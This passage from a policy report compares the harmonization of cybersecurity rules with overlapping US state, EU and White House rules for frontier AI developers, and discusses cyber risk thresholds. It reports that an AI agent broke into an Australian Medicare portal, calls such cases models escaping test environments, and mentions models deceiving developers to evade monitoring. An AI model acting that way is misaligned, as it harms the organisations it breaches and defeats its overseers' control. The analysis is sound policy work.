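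Recognition can spread such a mistake further. Suppose a laboratory has a 30% chance of missing a flaw. If three countries each ran an independent evaluation, the chance that all three would miss it would be 0.3³, or 2.7%. If two of them accepted the third's certificate, it would be 30%. In practice the gap would be smaller, because laboratories that apply the same criteria tend to overlook the same things. Three evaluations also cost three times as much, and most buyers would get better protection by spending the extra money on installing updates.

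A few famous flaws can't show whether certified products are more or less secure than others. Lipner reported in a 2008 conference talk that by the late 1990s, when researchers began hunting for vulnerabilities in commercial software, it was evident that evaluated products fared no better under attack than others. This was not based on a controlled comparison, and attackers focus on the most widely used products, which could skew the results. More recently, *sec-certs* (2023) used software to match tens of thousands of certification documents to a public vulnerability database, and found that certain security requirements were associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities. But vendors choose many of the requirements themselves, so the association may reflect which requirements careful vendors choose rather than the effect of the requirements.

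### Why the countries narrowed recognition

According to Lipner, some national schemes were questioning the process by 2005, and the members eventually concluded that the detailed product examinations they had agreed to recognise, with the design documents these required, brought no benefit. They switched to short lists of security features with specified tests. In 2014 the US scheme said that evaluating whole operating systems, the Orange Book's original purpose, didn't improve security enough to justify the cost.

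A new arrangement took effect in September 2014. Members now recognise certificates based on jointly written profiles, each of which sets out the requirements for one type of product, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* from BSI, the German cybersecurity agency. They recognise other certificates only up to level 2, down from level 4. A vendor can still show customers a level 4 certificate, but a foreign government only has to accept it as level 2.

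This was a setback for vendors with expensive certificates. But specified tests are better suited to mutual recognition, because two laboratories that run the same test should get the same result, while an evaluator's opinion of a long design document depends much more on who the evaluator is. The members accepted somewhat less thorough evaluations in return for results they could trust without repeating the work.

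Some European countries kept recognising each other's certificates at higher assurance levels, especially for smart cards, where a few experienced laboratories did most of the evaluations. The EU has since replaced its members' separate schemes with a single one. According to atsec's *One Year of EUCC*, the national schemes could not issue new certificates from the start of March 2026. The Common Criteria arrangement now has more than thirty member countries, so a certificate is valid in more places than in 2006, but it often proves less.

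### A shared core for banks' rules

The Common Criteria countries could replace their own schemes, but no single body could replace all US cybersecurity rules. In February 2013 President Obama ordered NIST to write a voluntary framework for critical infrastructure, such as power companies, hospitals and banks. NIST, which has no power over other agencies' regulations, held public workshops and published the Cybersecurity Framework a year later. The framework groups about a hundred desired outcomes under five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Next to each outcome, NIST listed the matching passages in existing standards. A 2024 revision added a sixth function, govern.

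The framework lists what an organisation should achieve, such as controlling who can log in to its systems, and lets the organisation choose the method. Regulators could therefore use its headings without agreeing on the details. Many did, but they kept issuing their own rules.

Banks faced more of these rules than almost anyone else. Several federal agencies examine banks, as do state regulators and, for large banks, foreign ones. In 2015 the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, through which the main federal bank regulators coordinate, published a common questionnaire called the Cybersecurity Assessment Tool. The regulators rarely updated it. In 2018 the industry's coordinating council, which later told the White House office how much time security chiefs spend on compliance, responded with a document now called the Cyber Risk Institute (CRI) Profile, after the non-profit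 that maintains it.

The CRI Profile takes the NIST framework as its core and maps financial regulations to it. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, writing on behalf of an industry coalition, this harmonizes more than 2,400 regulatory expectations into 277 control objectives. The number of objectives a bank has to address depends on its answers to a few questions about how much damage its failure would do to the economy. A small local bank has about half as many as a very large one.

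Harmonizing cybersecurity rules reduces the work by less than it reduces the number of headings, as with the AI obligations that Butt and colleagues merged. A bank can write one answer about backups for nine regulators, but that answer has to satisfy the strictest one.

How much work this saves depends on whether examiners accept the answer. In 2019 the examination council named the Profile, the NIST framework and some other tools as standardised ways for banks to assess themselves, but said it didn't endorse any particular tool. In 2024 it announced that it would retire its own questionnaire in August 2025, and again pointed banks to the Profile and its alternatives. It said examiners might still look at areas the tools didn't cover. One of the regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, reorganised its examiners' cybersecurity procedures around the NIST framework in 2023,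 which makes it easier for a bank to present its evidence in the order the examiner wants.

Examiners therefore accept the CRI Profile as a way to organise evidence but not as proof of compliance. A bank that has completed it still faces an examination from each regulator. This may explain why the industry's council was still complaining about compliance time in 2023, five years after the Profile came out. The burden might have been heavier without the Profile, but there seem to be no published figures on how many hours it has saved.

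The coalition also suggested copying FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, in which one assessment can serve every federal agency, though it conceded that certification is slow and expensive. FedRAMP is also an imperfect model for bank regulation. Federal agencies are the customers in FedRAMP, and Congress has told them to presume that an existing assessment is adequate. A bank regulator is responsible for determining whether a bank is safe, and would struggle to justify relying on someone else's review if the bank failed.

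### One incident report for many agencies

In March 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which covers a narrower problem, the reports that companies file after a cyber attack. It requires organisations in 16 sectors to tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) about a serious incident within 72 hours and about a ransom payment within 24 hours. These duties begin only when CISA's detailed rule takes effect. *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for Sweeping New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) quotes an estimate that about 316,000 organisations would have to comply. They include 72,000 defence contractors that already report incidents to the Department of Defense.

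Congress set up a council of federal agencies to reduce the overlap. According to *CISA Advances CIRCIA Reporting Rule Toward 2026 Deadline*, by the security company Bright Defense, the council reviewed 52 existing or proposed federal requirements for incident reports. In September 2023 it recommended that agencies adopt a model definition of a reportable incident, model deadlines and a model form, and look into a shared website for filing.

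Agencies could ignore these recommendations. According to *GAO Confirms Cyber Reporting Burdens as CIRCIA Rules Loom*, by the law firm Wiley, GAO's auditors found in July 2026 that agencies had not fully implemented the council's recommendations and that a separate forum for coordination among regulators had been inactive since late 2024. Congress had not ordered any agency to withdraw or reduce an older rule. Financial firms already fall under incident-reporting rules from eight federal bodies, and CISA would become the ninth.

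CIRCIA's one exception for duplicate reports lets a company skip the report to CISA if it has already sent another agency substantially similar information within a similar time. But the other agency must first have signed an agreement with CISA to share reports, and the exception covers only the report to CISA, not those to other agencies. Suppose a company reports each incident to three agencies and spends five hours on every report. CIRCIA raises the total from 15 hours to 20 if none of the three has an agreement with CISA, and leaves it at 15 if one does. The total would fall to five only if all three agencies agreed to accept the report to CISA in place of their own, which the law doesn't require.

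CISA published a proposed rule on cyber incident reporting in April 2024. Companies objected that it covered too many organisations and too many minor incidents, and that it did little to align with other rules, as *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) recounts. The agency missed its legal deadline of October 2025 and then a target of May 2026. After it held public meetings with companies in 2026, the government set a new target of September, according to Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026).

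The CIRCIA rule reached the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and was still there on November 10, when *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) was published. More than four years after Congress passed the law, only civilian federal agencies had to report incidents to CISA. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) reports that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said "a lot of attention" went into fitting the final rule into existing requirements. The government hadn't released the final text by early October, when *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* listed harmonization among the issues still open.

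Other agencies are going ahead with their own rules. Starks (2026), in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data*, reports that the government is also close to finishing rules that would make contractors report breaches of certain sensitive information within 72 hours. A contractor that runs critical infrastructure could have to report the same attack under both sets of rules. The shared deadline would help a little, since the company could prepare both reports together.

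CISA didn't need the rule to introduce a new form on November 9 for voluntary reports and those from federal agencies. On the form, CISA asks companies to describe an attack in the terms of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of the methods that attackers use on ordinary computer networks. If two hospitals report the same method in the same words, an analyst is more likely to notice that the attacks are connected. Other agencies could copy these questions into their own forms without changing who has to report to them.

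### The EU's single entry point

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point for reporting cybersecurity incidents, to be run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Under existing rules, a European hospital hit by ransomware may have to warn a cybersecurity authority within 24 hours and, if patients' data is at risk, a data protection authority within 72 hours. With the single entry point, an organization would submit its information once, and the system would pass it to each authority entitled to receive it. The proposal covers reports required by several laws, including those on network security, personal data, financial firms and digital identity.

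The authorities would keep their powers and most of their separate duties under this plan. The proposal would change one of the underlying rules by giving companies 96 hours instead of 72 to report a personal data breach to the authorities, and by exempting breaches that are unlikely to pose a high risk to anyone. Otherwise, a company would still have to work out which laws apply and when each deadline ends.

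CIRCIA creates a new recipient for incident reports, while the European proposal would create a shared route to the existing recipients. The European approach should reduce repeated data entry more, and it doesn't depend on dozens of agreements between agencies. It would do less to reduce the work of preparing answers, because authorities need different information. After an attack on a hospital, for example, a cybersecurity authority wants to know whether the hospital can still treat patients, while a data protection authority wants to know whose records the attackers saw. A good shared form would still need both questions, but it would ask for the time of the attack only once. A single system would also hold details of many companies' weaknesses, so attackers would have a strong reason to break into it.

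The EU has withdrawn duplicate duties in at least one field, finance. Since its law on the digital resilience of financial firms took effect in January 2025, payment companies have reported incidents under that law instead of an older payments law, and banks have followed it instead of the general reporting rules on network security. European legislators could remove the overlap because they had written all three laws.

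### Authority, old rules and shared definitions

| Case | Who could harmonize | Were old rules withdrawn? | What became common |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS | Card companies, through contracts | Mostly, but each kept its own enforcement | Controls and assessments |
| Common Criteria | Governments that ran the old schemes | Yes | Criteria, then specified tests |
| NIST framework and CRI Profile | Nobody with power over all the rules | No | Vocabulary and a map of the rules |
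| CIRCIA | CISA, but only for its own rule | No | Undecided until the final rule |
| EU single entry point (proposed) | EU legislators | Mostly not | The place and form for reports |

Duplicate work fell most clearly when the bodies that had written the old rules agreed to give them up, as the card companies and the Common Criteria governments did. CISA and NIST had enough expertise and goodwill, but CISA can't repeal a banking regulator's rule, and NIST never had any rules to give up. An official inventory of duplicate rules is useful, but the agencies it lists answer to different laws and congressional committees, and each has its own reasons to want a report. Congress could have ordered them to accept a shared report. It asked them to coordinate instead, and one of the forums for that coordination stopped operating within about a year of the council's recommendations.

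Withdrawing old rules carries a risk that a crosswalk doesn't, because everyone then depends on the new rule being right. The card companies' standard required shops everywhere to use the same controls, including passwords that expired every 90 days. The Orange Book shows the same danger on a larger scale. It called for secure systems to label every file by secrecy and stop any program from passing secret information to people without clearance, and it assumed that commercial customers would want this too. By 1990 it was clear that they didn't, and Lipner counts the years of research and development spent on this approach as a blind alley.

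Shared definitions carry less of this risk. If every agency defined a reportable incident the same way, companies could still choose how to prevent one, and researchers could compare the results. The same is true of shared numbers for identifying software flaws. A bad definition can still do harm by leaving out incidents that matter, but a regulator can usually correct it without making thousands of companies rebuild their systems. So it is odd that US agencies have made so little progress on the definition and deadlines their own council drafted. Agencies may resist because the definition determines which incidents companies report to them. A bank regulator might want to know about a two-hour failure of cash machines that CISA would consider too small to report.

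These cases don't settle whether harmonization weakens requirements, a risk that participants in the 2026 Forum for Cooperation on AI were warned about. The CRI Profile leaves every rule in force, so it can't weaken any of them. The Common Criteria countries did lower the highest level they had to accept from one another, from level 4 to level 2 for most certificates without a joint profile, because they doubted that deeper examinations made products safer. The new limit applied only to recognition, so a country could still demand more for its own systems. The European countries that trusted each other's laboratories also went on accepting higher levels.

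## The overlapping rules for frontier AI developers

Most attempts to harmonize cybersecurity rules came after companies had spent years complying with them. The rules for frontier AI are newer, and legislators have borrowed from each other from the start. In December 2026, a leading American developer that also sells in Europe has to plan for laws in California, New York and Illinois, the EU's AI Act and its code of practice, and promises to the White House.

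*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary commitments on frontier AI. All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish at least a redacted version, and assess and mitigate the risks of their models. They differ more in which models and harms they cover, who checks the developers' work, and how quickly developers must report incidents.

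### How New York and Illinois built on California's law

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* notes that much of the law codifies what the major companies already claimed to do.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025, three months before California's governor signed SB 53. It would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendment, which became law in March 2026, brought New York "neatly into alignment with California", according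 to IAPP's *The new frontier*. It removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

New York still went further than California in two ways. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. The duties start in January 2027, according to *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition to state-level laws*. That article also says annual audits are compulsory, but CSIS found that legislators had removed the outside audit requirement after fierce opposition. Under the final law, developers need only disclose whether they used an outside audit.

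Illinois followed in mid-2026 with a law based on the other two, as KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) explains. Its biggest addition is a compulsory independent audit. Both of the other states had dropped a similar requirement from their laws. California's legislators added theirs to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote.

GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* suggests that the states coordinated on purpose, with California contributing transparency, New York an oversight office and Illinois the audits. Whether or not they did, the sequence is evidence on whether harmonization weakens requirements. New York's law became weaker when the legislature aligned it with California's. The governor might never have signed the stricter version, though, so comparing the two probably overstates the loss. Illinois still added audits to the shared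 text, and starting from that text may have made the addition easier, since legislators there had only one major new duty to argue about.

### What the EU's rules add

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, 3% would be $600 million, which is 600 times the maximum fine for a single violation of SB 53.

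The EU AI Act requires developers whose models pose what it calls systemic risk to test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The code of practice sets out one way to do this. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined in July 2025, but a company that doesn't sign still has to show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements.

CSIS found that EU rules cover more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any current state law. Under the American bills, a risk is catastrophic only if it could kill or injure dozens of people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The EU rules also cover large-scale manipulation, violations of rights and disruption of infrastructure. If a model were very good at deceiving voters, its developer would have to address that risk in its European framework but could leave it out of its Californian one.

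The three state laws are reasonably comparable to the AI Act in the paperwork they require from frontier developers. But they have no equivalent of the Act's rules on hiring software or credit scoring, and even for frontier models they cover a much narrower set of dangers. It is therefore a stretch for the GW Regulatory Studies Center to say that they are pulling American regulation towards something comparable to the Act.

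### One White House agreement with two names

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page agreement on frontier models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new term for AI. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) gives the signed text's title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

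The "Joint Commitment" and the "Accord" are almost certainly the same document. Both accounts give the same date, signers and four commitments. The document appears to be titled "Joint Commitment", while the White House calls it an "Accord". A list of AI frameworks that included both names would count it twice.

The companies agreed to set up four layers of oversight:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and after release. They should also stop models from hacking into other systems.
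- An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path towards a self-regulatory standard but says it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

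The original text had no deadlines, so on December 3 the White House and the companies agreed on the ones listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will also "aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by then, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

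Companies have to hire their auditors a month before they need any standards to audit against, which is a little odd. An auditor could help write the standards during that month, but it would then be partly checking its own work. As Stan points out, the auditors also have no deadline for finishing. Each company picks its own auditor, and the findings go to the company's board, so outsiders may never learn how demanding the audit was.

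The accord is one of several voluntary arrangements with the federal government. CSIS describes a June 2026 executive order that invites companies to give the government access to their models before release. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has separate testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In August, the White House and the leading developers agreed on another voluntary framework, but the government kept the text private, which annoyed smaller companies (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). Companies without access to the text can't copy good practice from it.

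### The main rules side by side

| Rule | Who it covers | Framework | Testing | Outside check | Incident deadline | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers; the framework duty applies above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow | Assess catastrophic risks and summarise the results at release | Disclose whether used | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Fines up to $1 million per violation |
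| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as California | Publish and follow | Much the same as California | Disclose whether used | 72 hours | Fines up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same as California | Publish and follow | Assess catastrophic risks | Required | Must report to the state | Binding state law |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | General-purpose models, with the heaviest duties for systemic risk | Code signatories send theirs to the AI Office | Required | Code calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions | Two to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | Fines up to 3% of revenue or €15 million |
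| White House accord | Six signatories | Minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 | Monitor models in training and after release | Hire an auditor by December 31, 2026 | None | Voluntary |

The lists of companies differ too. Microsoft and Amazon have published frontier safety frameworks, but neither is among the accord's six signatories. Meta signed the accord after rejecting the European code.

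### Which overlaps are duplication, variety or conflict

The framework requirements mostly duplicate one another. A developer can write one framework that covers the EU's longer list of risks and use it in all three states. AEI likewise describes transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as common to the three state laws. The extra work is in making separate filings and checking, each time a law changes, that the shared framework still satisfies it.

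Incident reports also duplicate each other, though one state's deadline is stricter. If an incident counts in both New York and California, the developer needs its facts ready within New York's 72 hours, and California's longer deadline only gives it time to correct them. It could send both states the same report on the third day and an update on the fifteenth.

The outside checks differ more usefully, because they can catch different problems. Under the accord, an auditor examines whether a company's controls are working. Under the European code, outside evaluators test the model itself, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified. An auditor might confirm that a developer ran every test in its framework but miss a danger that none of the tests covered, while an evaluator might find that danger but not notice that the developer had skipped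 half of its own tests. A developer that goes through both checks could show regulators which found more by sharing the results.

The rules also differ in which dangers they cover, but this difference is much less informative. A developer that operates everywhere has to prepare for the longest list of dangers, so nobody can see how it would have behaved under a shorter one.

Outright conflicts are hard to find. Publishing a framework could help attackers if it described a company's defences, but the laws let developers redact sensitive details. Export controls could more plausibly create a conflict. According to CSIS, the US government ordered on June 12, 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models be closed to people who weren't US citizens. The AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. A developer couldn't obey both such an order and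 such a demand for the same model. This may seldom happen, because a model that Europeans can't use probably isn't on the European market.

### The Medicare breach

The same rules can overlap heavily and still miss an incident. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government found out only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Mascellino counts it among the cases in which models escaped their test environments.

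SB 53 was already in force, but as with the Hugging Face break-in, it probably didn't require OpenAI to report the Medicare breach, since the breach isn't known to have injured anyone. An incident that injures nobody can still count if a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but nothing public about the Medicare breach clearly fits that description. If the breach had counted, OpenAI would have had to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it.

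New York's deadline would have been 72 hours, but its law doesn't apply until January 2027. Since the amendment, its definitions have been close to California's. Illinois enacted its law at about the time of the breach and borrowed from both. A similar incident in 2027 could therefore fall outside all three laws for the same reason, which would be less likely if each law used different definitions.

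Europe's rules come closest to requiring a report. Under the code of practice, a developer that learns its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach has five days to send a first report to the AI Office. Whether a breach with minor effects counts as serious is a matter of judgement. The portal was in Australia, and if the agent was running on an unreleased model, OpenAI could argue that the model wasn't on the European market. The accord didn't exist until September, and it doesn't require companies to report incidents externally.

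Even if the authorities in California, New York, Illinois and the EU had all received a report, the organisation that the model broke into might not have been told. The rules in California, New York and the EU don't require a developer to notify an organisation its model has broken into. Ordinary data-breach laws, including Australia's, generally require the organisation that holds the data to report a breach. That works if the organisation notices the intrusion, but here the developer was in a better position to know about it.

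Australia's government has since announced plans for new obligations on AI companies. The most useful obligation in this case would have been a duty to notify the victim promptly, whatever the size of the harm. If OpenAI discovered the breach in June, a 72-hour limit would have required it to tell Canberra by early July at the latest. A new Australian rule would give developers another report to file, but the existing reports don't serve the same purpose.

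Reporting deadlines also start only when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its agents badly can report very late without breaking the rule. The accord addresses part of this problem by calling, in its first layer, for controls on models that hack into other systems, but it doesn't require developers to report incidents. The state laws do, but they leave out most break-ins. A developer could therefore comply fully with the accord, detect another Medicare breach within an hour and fix the cause without telling anyone in Australia.

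### When a federal rule can replace a state one

The three states have tried to avoid the problem Congress created with its cyber incident law, which added a federal reporting requirement without removing the older ones. Each state's AI law specifies how a federal rule could replace it.

Under the procedure Morrison Foerster describes, a state agency first designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer can then file a declaration that it will follow the federal requirements. As long as it follows them, the state treats it as complying with the matching state duties. If it violates them, it also violates state law.

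In California and New York, this works only for incident reports. Illinois also allows it for the safety framework and the independent audit, which are probably the most expensive duties in its law. A good federal audit rule could therefore spare developers a separate Illinois audit, but a federal framework rule wouldn't replace those in California and New York.

If a developer has to report an incident to all three states and the EU, and needs 40 hours to establish the facts and ten hours to write each report, the total is 80 hours. A new federal report would raise that to 90 if no state accepted it in place of its own. If all three did, the developer would write only the federal and European reports, and the total would fall to 60. Forty of those hours would still go to the investigation, which the developer has to do however many reports it writes.

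The requirement that federal rules be at least substantially equivalent to state rules makes it harder for harmonization to lower standards. It also gives state officials a lot of discretion, because they decide what is equivalent. An agency that preferred its own form could refuse to designate any federal rule as equivalent. The clauses let a federal rule replace a state one, but they don't require New York to accept a report written for California, even though the two laws are now very similar.

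For now, there is little to designate. The accord includes no incident reports that California or New York could accept. It does promise an outside audit, but the promise is voluntary and has no completion date, so Illinois would have trouble treating it as equivalent to a legal requirement.

The clauses may also help the state laws survive legal challenges. Courts sometimes find that a federal law overrides state laws even when Congress didn't say so, for instance because a company can't reasonably follow both. Morrison Foerster argues that courts are less likely to find this when the state law already accommodates federal rules.

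### What the states can test

CSIS describes the states as test beds whose experience should inform a federal law. In support of SB 53, the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* similarly argues that Congress could learn from the evidence that developers disclose and California checks.

This is a good argument for having at least one such law, since Congress would otherwise write rules with much less information, but it is a weaker argument for having several. Researchers could learn from fifty breach-notification laws because identity theft happens to people in particular states, but frontier AI laws apply to the same few companies. If an Illinois audit leads OpenAI to fix a fault in its monitoring, people in California benefit just as much, so a study comparing incidents in the two states would find no difference even if the audits worked very well.

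Once New York's law applies, officials could still compare its 72-hour reports with the ones California receives later about the same incidents. If the early reports are mostly right, there is little reason to wait 15 days. If half of them are wrong about the cause, a short first notice followed by a fuller report might be better. Researchers could also compare developers just above the $500 million revenue line with those just below it, although there may be too few of either.

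State officials would need to see each other's confidential reports to do the first of these. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sending the reports through a secure platform that state financial regulators already use. This is easier because New York chose a financial regulator to oversee AI developers. Sharing reports this way would also let a state without a frontier AI law learn about dangers in models its residents use, at no extra cost to developers.

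The states have also tested only rules that a governor would sign. CSIS found that the most burdensome proposals failed and that the modest ones, which resemble what companies were already doing, became law. California's vetoed SB 1047, for example, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes this requirement, so nobody has learned whether it works.

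### The case for one national law

Opponents of state AI laws want Congress to preempt, or override, them. Thierer warned in R Street Institute testimony to Congress, *Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, that more than 1,000 AI bills were pending across the country, including almost 50 in California and over 130 in New York. Thierer also argued that the idea of states as laboratories no longer works when one or two large states in effect set the rules for everyone.

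The number of bills is a poor measure of the burden on frontier developers. Most never become law, and many concern other subjects, such as chatbots for children or software for hiring. Only three states have passed frontier laws of this kind, and those laws are very similar.

Thierer's second point is stronger, and later evidence supports it. New York rewrote its law to match California's, Illinois built on both, and KPMG suggests that the result could become a "de facto" national standard. People in Texas or Ohio had no vote on it. But this complaint is hard to reconcile with the first. If California is setting the rules for the whole country, developers face something close to a single national law, written by a state legislature instead of Congress, rather than a patchwork of fifty different laws.

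Federal officials also have advantages that no state can match. They have classified information about biological weapons and foreign hackers, and they already test models before release. In a case like the Medicare breach, a federal agency could warn the Australian government through established channels, while a state emergency office would have to work out whom to call. These are good reasons for federal oversight, but they don't show that state laws must be removed, since a developer could report to both federal and state officials, and the interoperability clauses would reduce the extra work.

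Congress hasn't agreed on a replacement. In 2025 it considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws and dropped it. That December, Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding. An executive order can't repeal a state law, however. Six months later, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) found that states were regulating AI more than before, but with narrower bills. In March 2026 the White House recommended a light national law that would override state laws. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes two further proposals from June: a blueprint by OpenAI and a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act.

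The effect of preemption on safety depends on what replaces the state laws. The accord's signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn their commitments into law. If Congress enacted only those four layers and overrode the state laws, every covered developer would need an outside auditor, which California and New York don't require. But developers would no longer have to publish their frameworks or report incidents to any American authority, and the public would depend on each company's board to act on what the auditor found.

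## Proposals for a common minimum for frontier AI

Congress could also leave the state laws in place and set only a common minimum that every developer must meet. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, published in July 2026, tries to work out where to set that minimum for three dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI that speeds up AI research. Each minimum would need to define the level of danger at which stronger safeguards become mandatory and a shared way to measure whether a model has reached it.

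### How three companies' cyber thresholds differ

A model crosses Google DeepMind's threshold if it gives enough help with major cyberattacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". OpenAI's thresholds depend on what a model can do rather than on expected harm. Its "High" level covers models that remove obstacles to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Its "Critical" level covers models that can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on them from a general instruction.

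Anthropic had no cyber threshold. An earlier version of its policy said it wasn't yet clear where to set one, and version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped the cyber category.

These differences had practical effects in April 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute tests whether a model can complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts. OpenAI rated the model High, added safeguards and started a programme for trusted users. Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. Anthropic may still have taken precautions, but its thresholds didn't require any.

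Some documents in this comparison are no longer the latest. The paper uses Google DeepMind's framework from September 2025, but Google released version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April. It uses OpenAI's Preparedness Framework from April 2025, but OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* now also has risk tiers for cyberattacks. New documents don't always change the thresholds, but a regulator should repeat the comparison with current versions before basing a common minimum on it.

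### Measuring danger as expected harm

The paper compares a threshold about harm with one about ability by converting both into expected harm. For each type of attack, it multiplies the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the harm per success. It then subtracts the harm that would have happened without AI and adds up the results across attack types.

Here is an example with invented numbers and two types of attack:

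| Type of attack | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Loss per success | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scams without AI | 100,000 | 1% | $1,000 | $1 million |
| Scams with AI | 150,000 | 2% | $1,000 | $3 million |
| Network break-ins without AI | 100 | 10% | $1 million | $10 million |
| Network break-ins with AI | 120 | 15% | $1 million | $18 million |

AI adds $2 million of harm from scams and $8 million from break-ins, or $10 million in total.

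That total assumes anyone can use the model through the developer's website or software interface. For other kinds of release, the paper multiplies the total by an exposure factor. It sets the factor at 2 if the developer publishes the model's weights, because users can then remove the safeguards, so the harm in the example would be $20 million. If only vetted customers had access and the factor were 0.05, the harm would be $500,000. A floor that allowed at most $1 million of extra harm would require the developer to cut exposure to a tenth of the level for public access.

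Under vetted access, the paper uses different factors for different attackers. Identity checks keep out most petty criminals, but a foreign intelligence service can pose as a legitimate customer.

### What the cyber figures rest on

The real calculation starts from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The researchers divided this cost among ten types of attack and estimated that a model like Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year if the public had access to it.

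They compare this with SB 53's $1 billion threshold for catastrophic damage. To get below it, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level. The comparison is loose, as they acknowledge, because California's figure is for a single incident and theirs is a year's total of mostly small crimes.

Most of the other inputs are the researchers' own estimates. They chose the figures for the ten types of attack to add up to $500 billion, and they cite no source for the exposure factors. Their two methods of estimating the chance of a successful attack on a company network gave 8.4% and 60%. They used the higher figure, which comes from Mythos Preview's test results.

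They also left out AI's benefits to defenders. If defensive AI prevented three-quarters of the added harm from scams and other low-skill attacks, the total would fall to about $31 billion. That is far above $1 billion, so their conclusion about public access would still hold. Their conclusion that vetted access could be safe enough is much less certain, because it depends directly on the exposure factors.

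A bigger problem with using these sums to set a common minimum is that nearly three-quarters of the $67.9 billion comes from low-skill attacks. The researchers calculate that the total would still be $49.9 billion for a model that never completed the network test. By this measure, public access to much weaker models would already exceed the limit about fiftyfold.

The researchers therefore base their proposed floor on the network test rather than the dollar figures. Stronger safeguards would begin once a model completed the test at all, using no more than 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes). No model released before 2026 had done so. This is a good trigger in that outsiders can check it and nobody has to defend a particular percentage.

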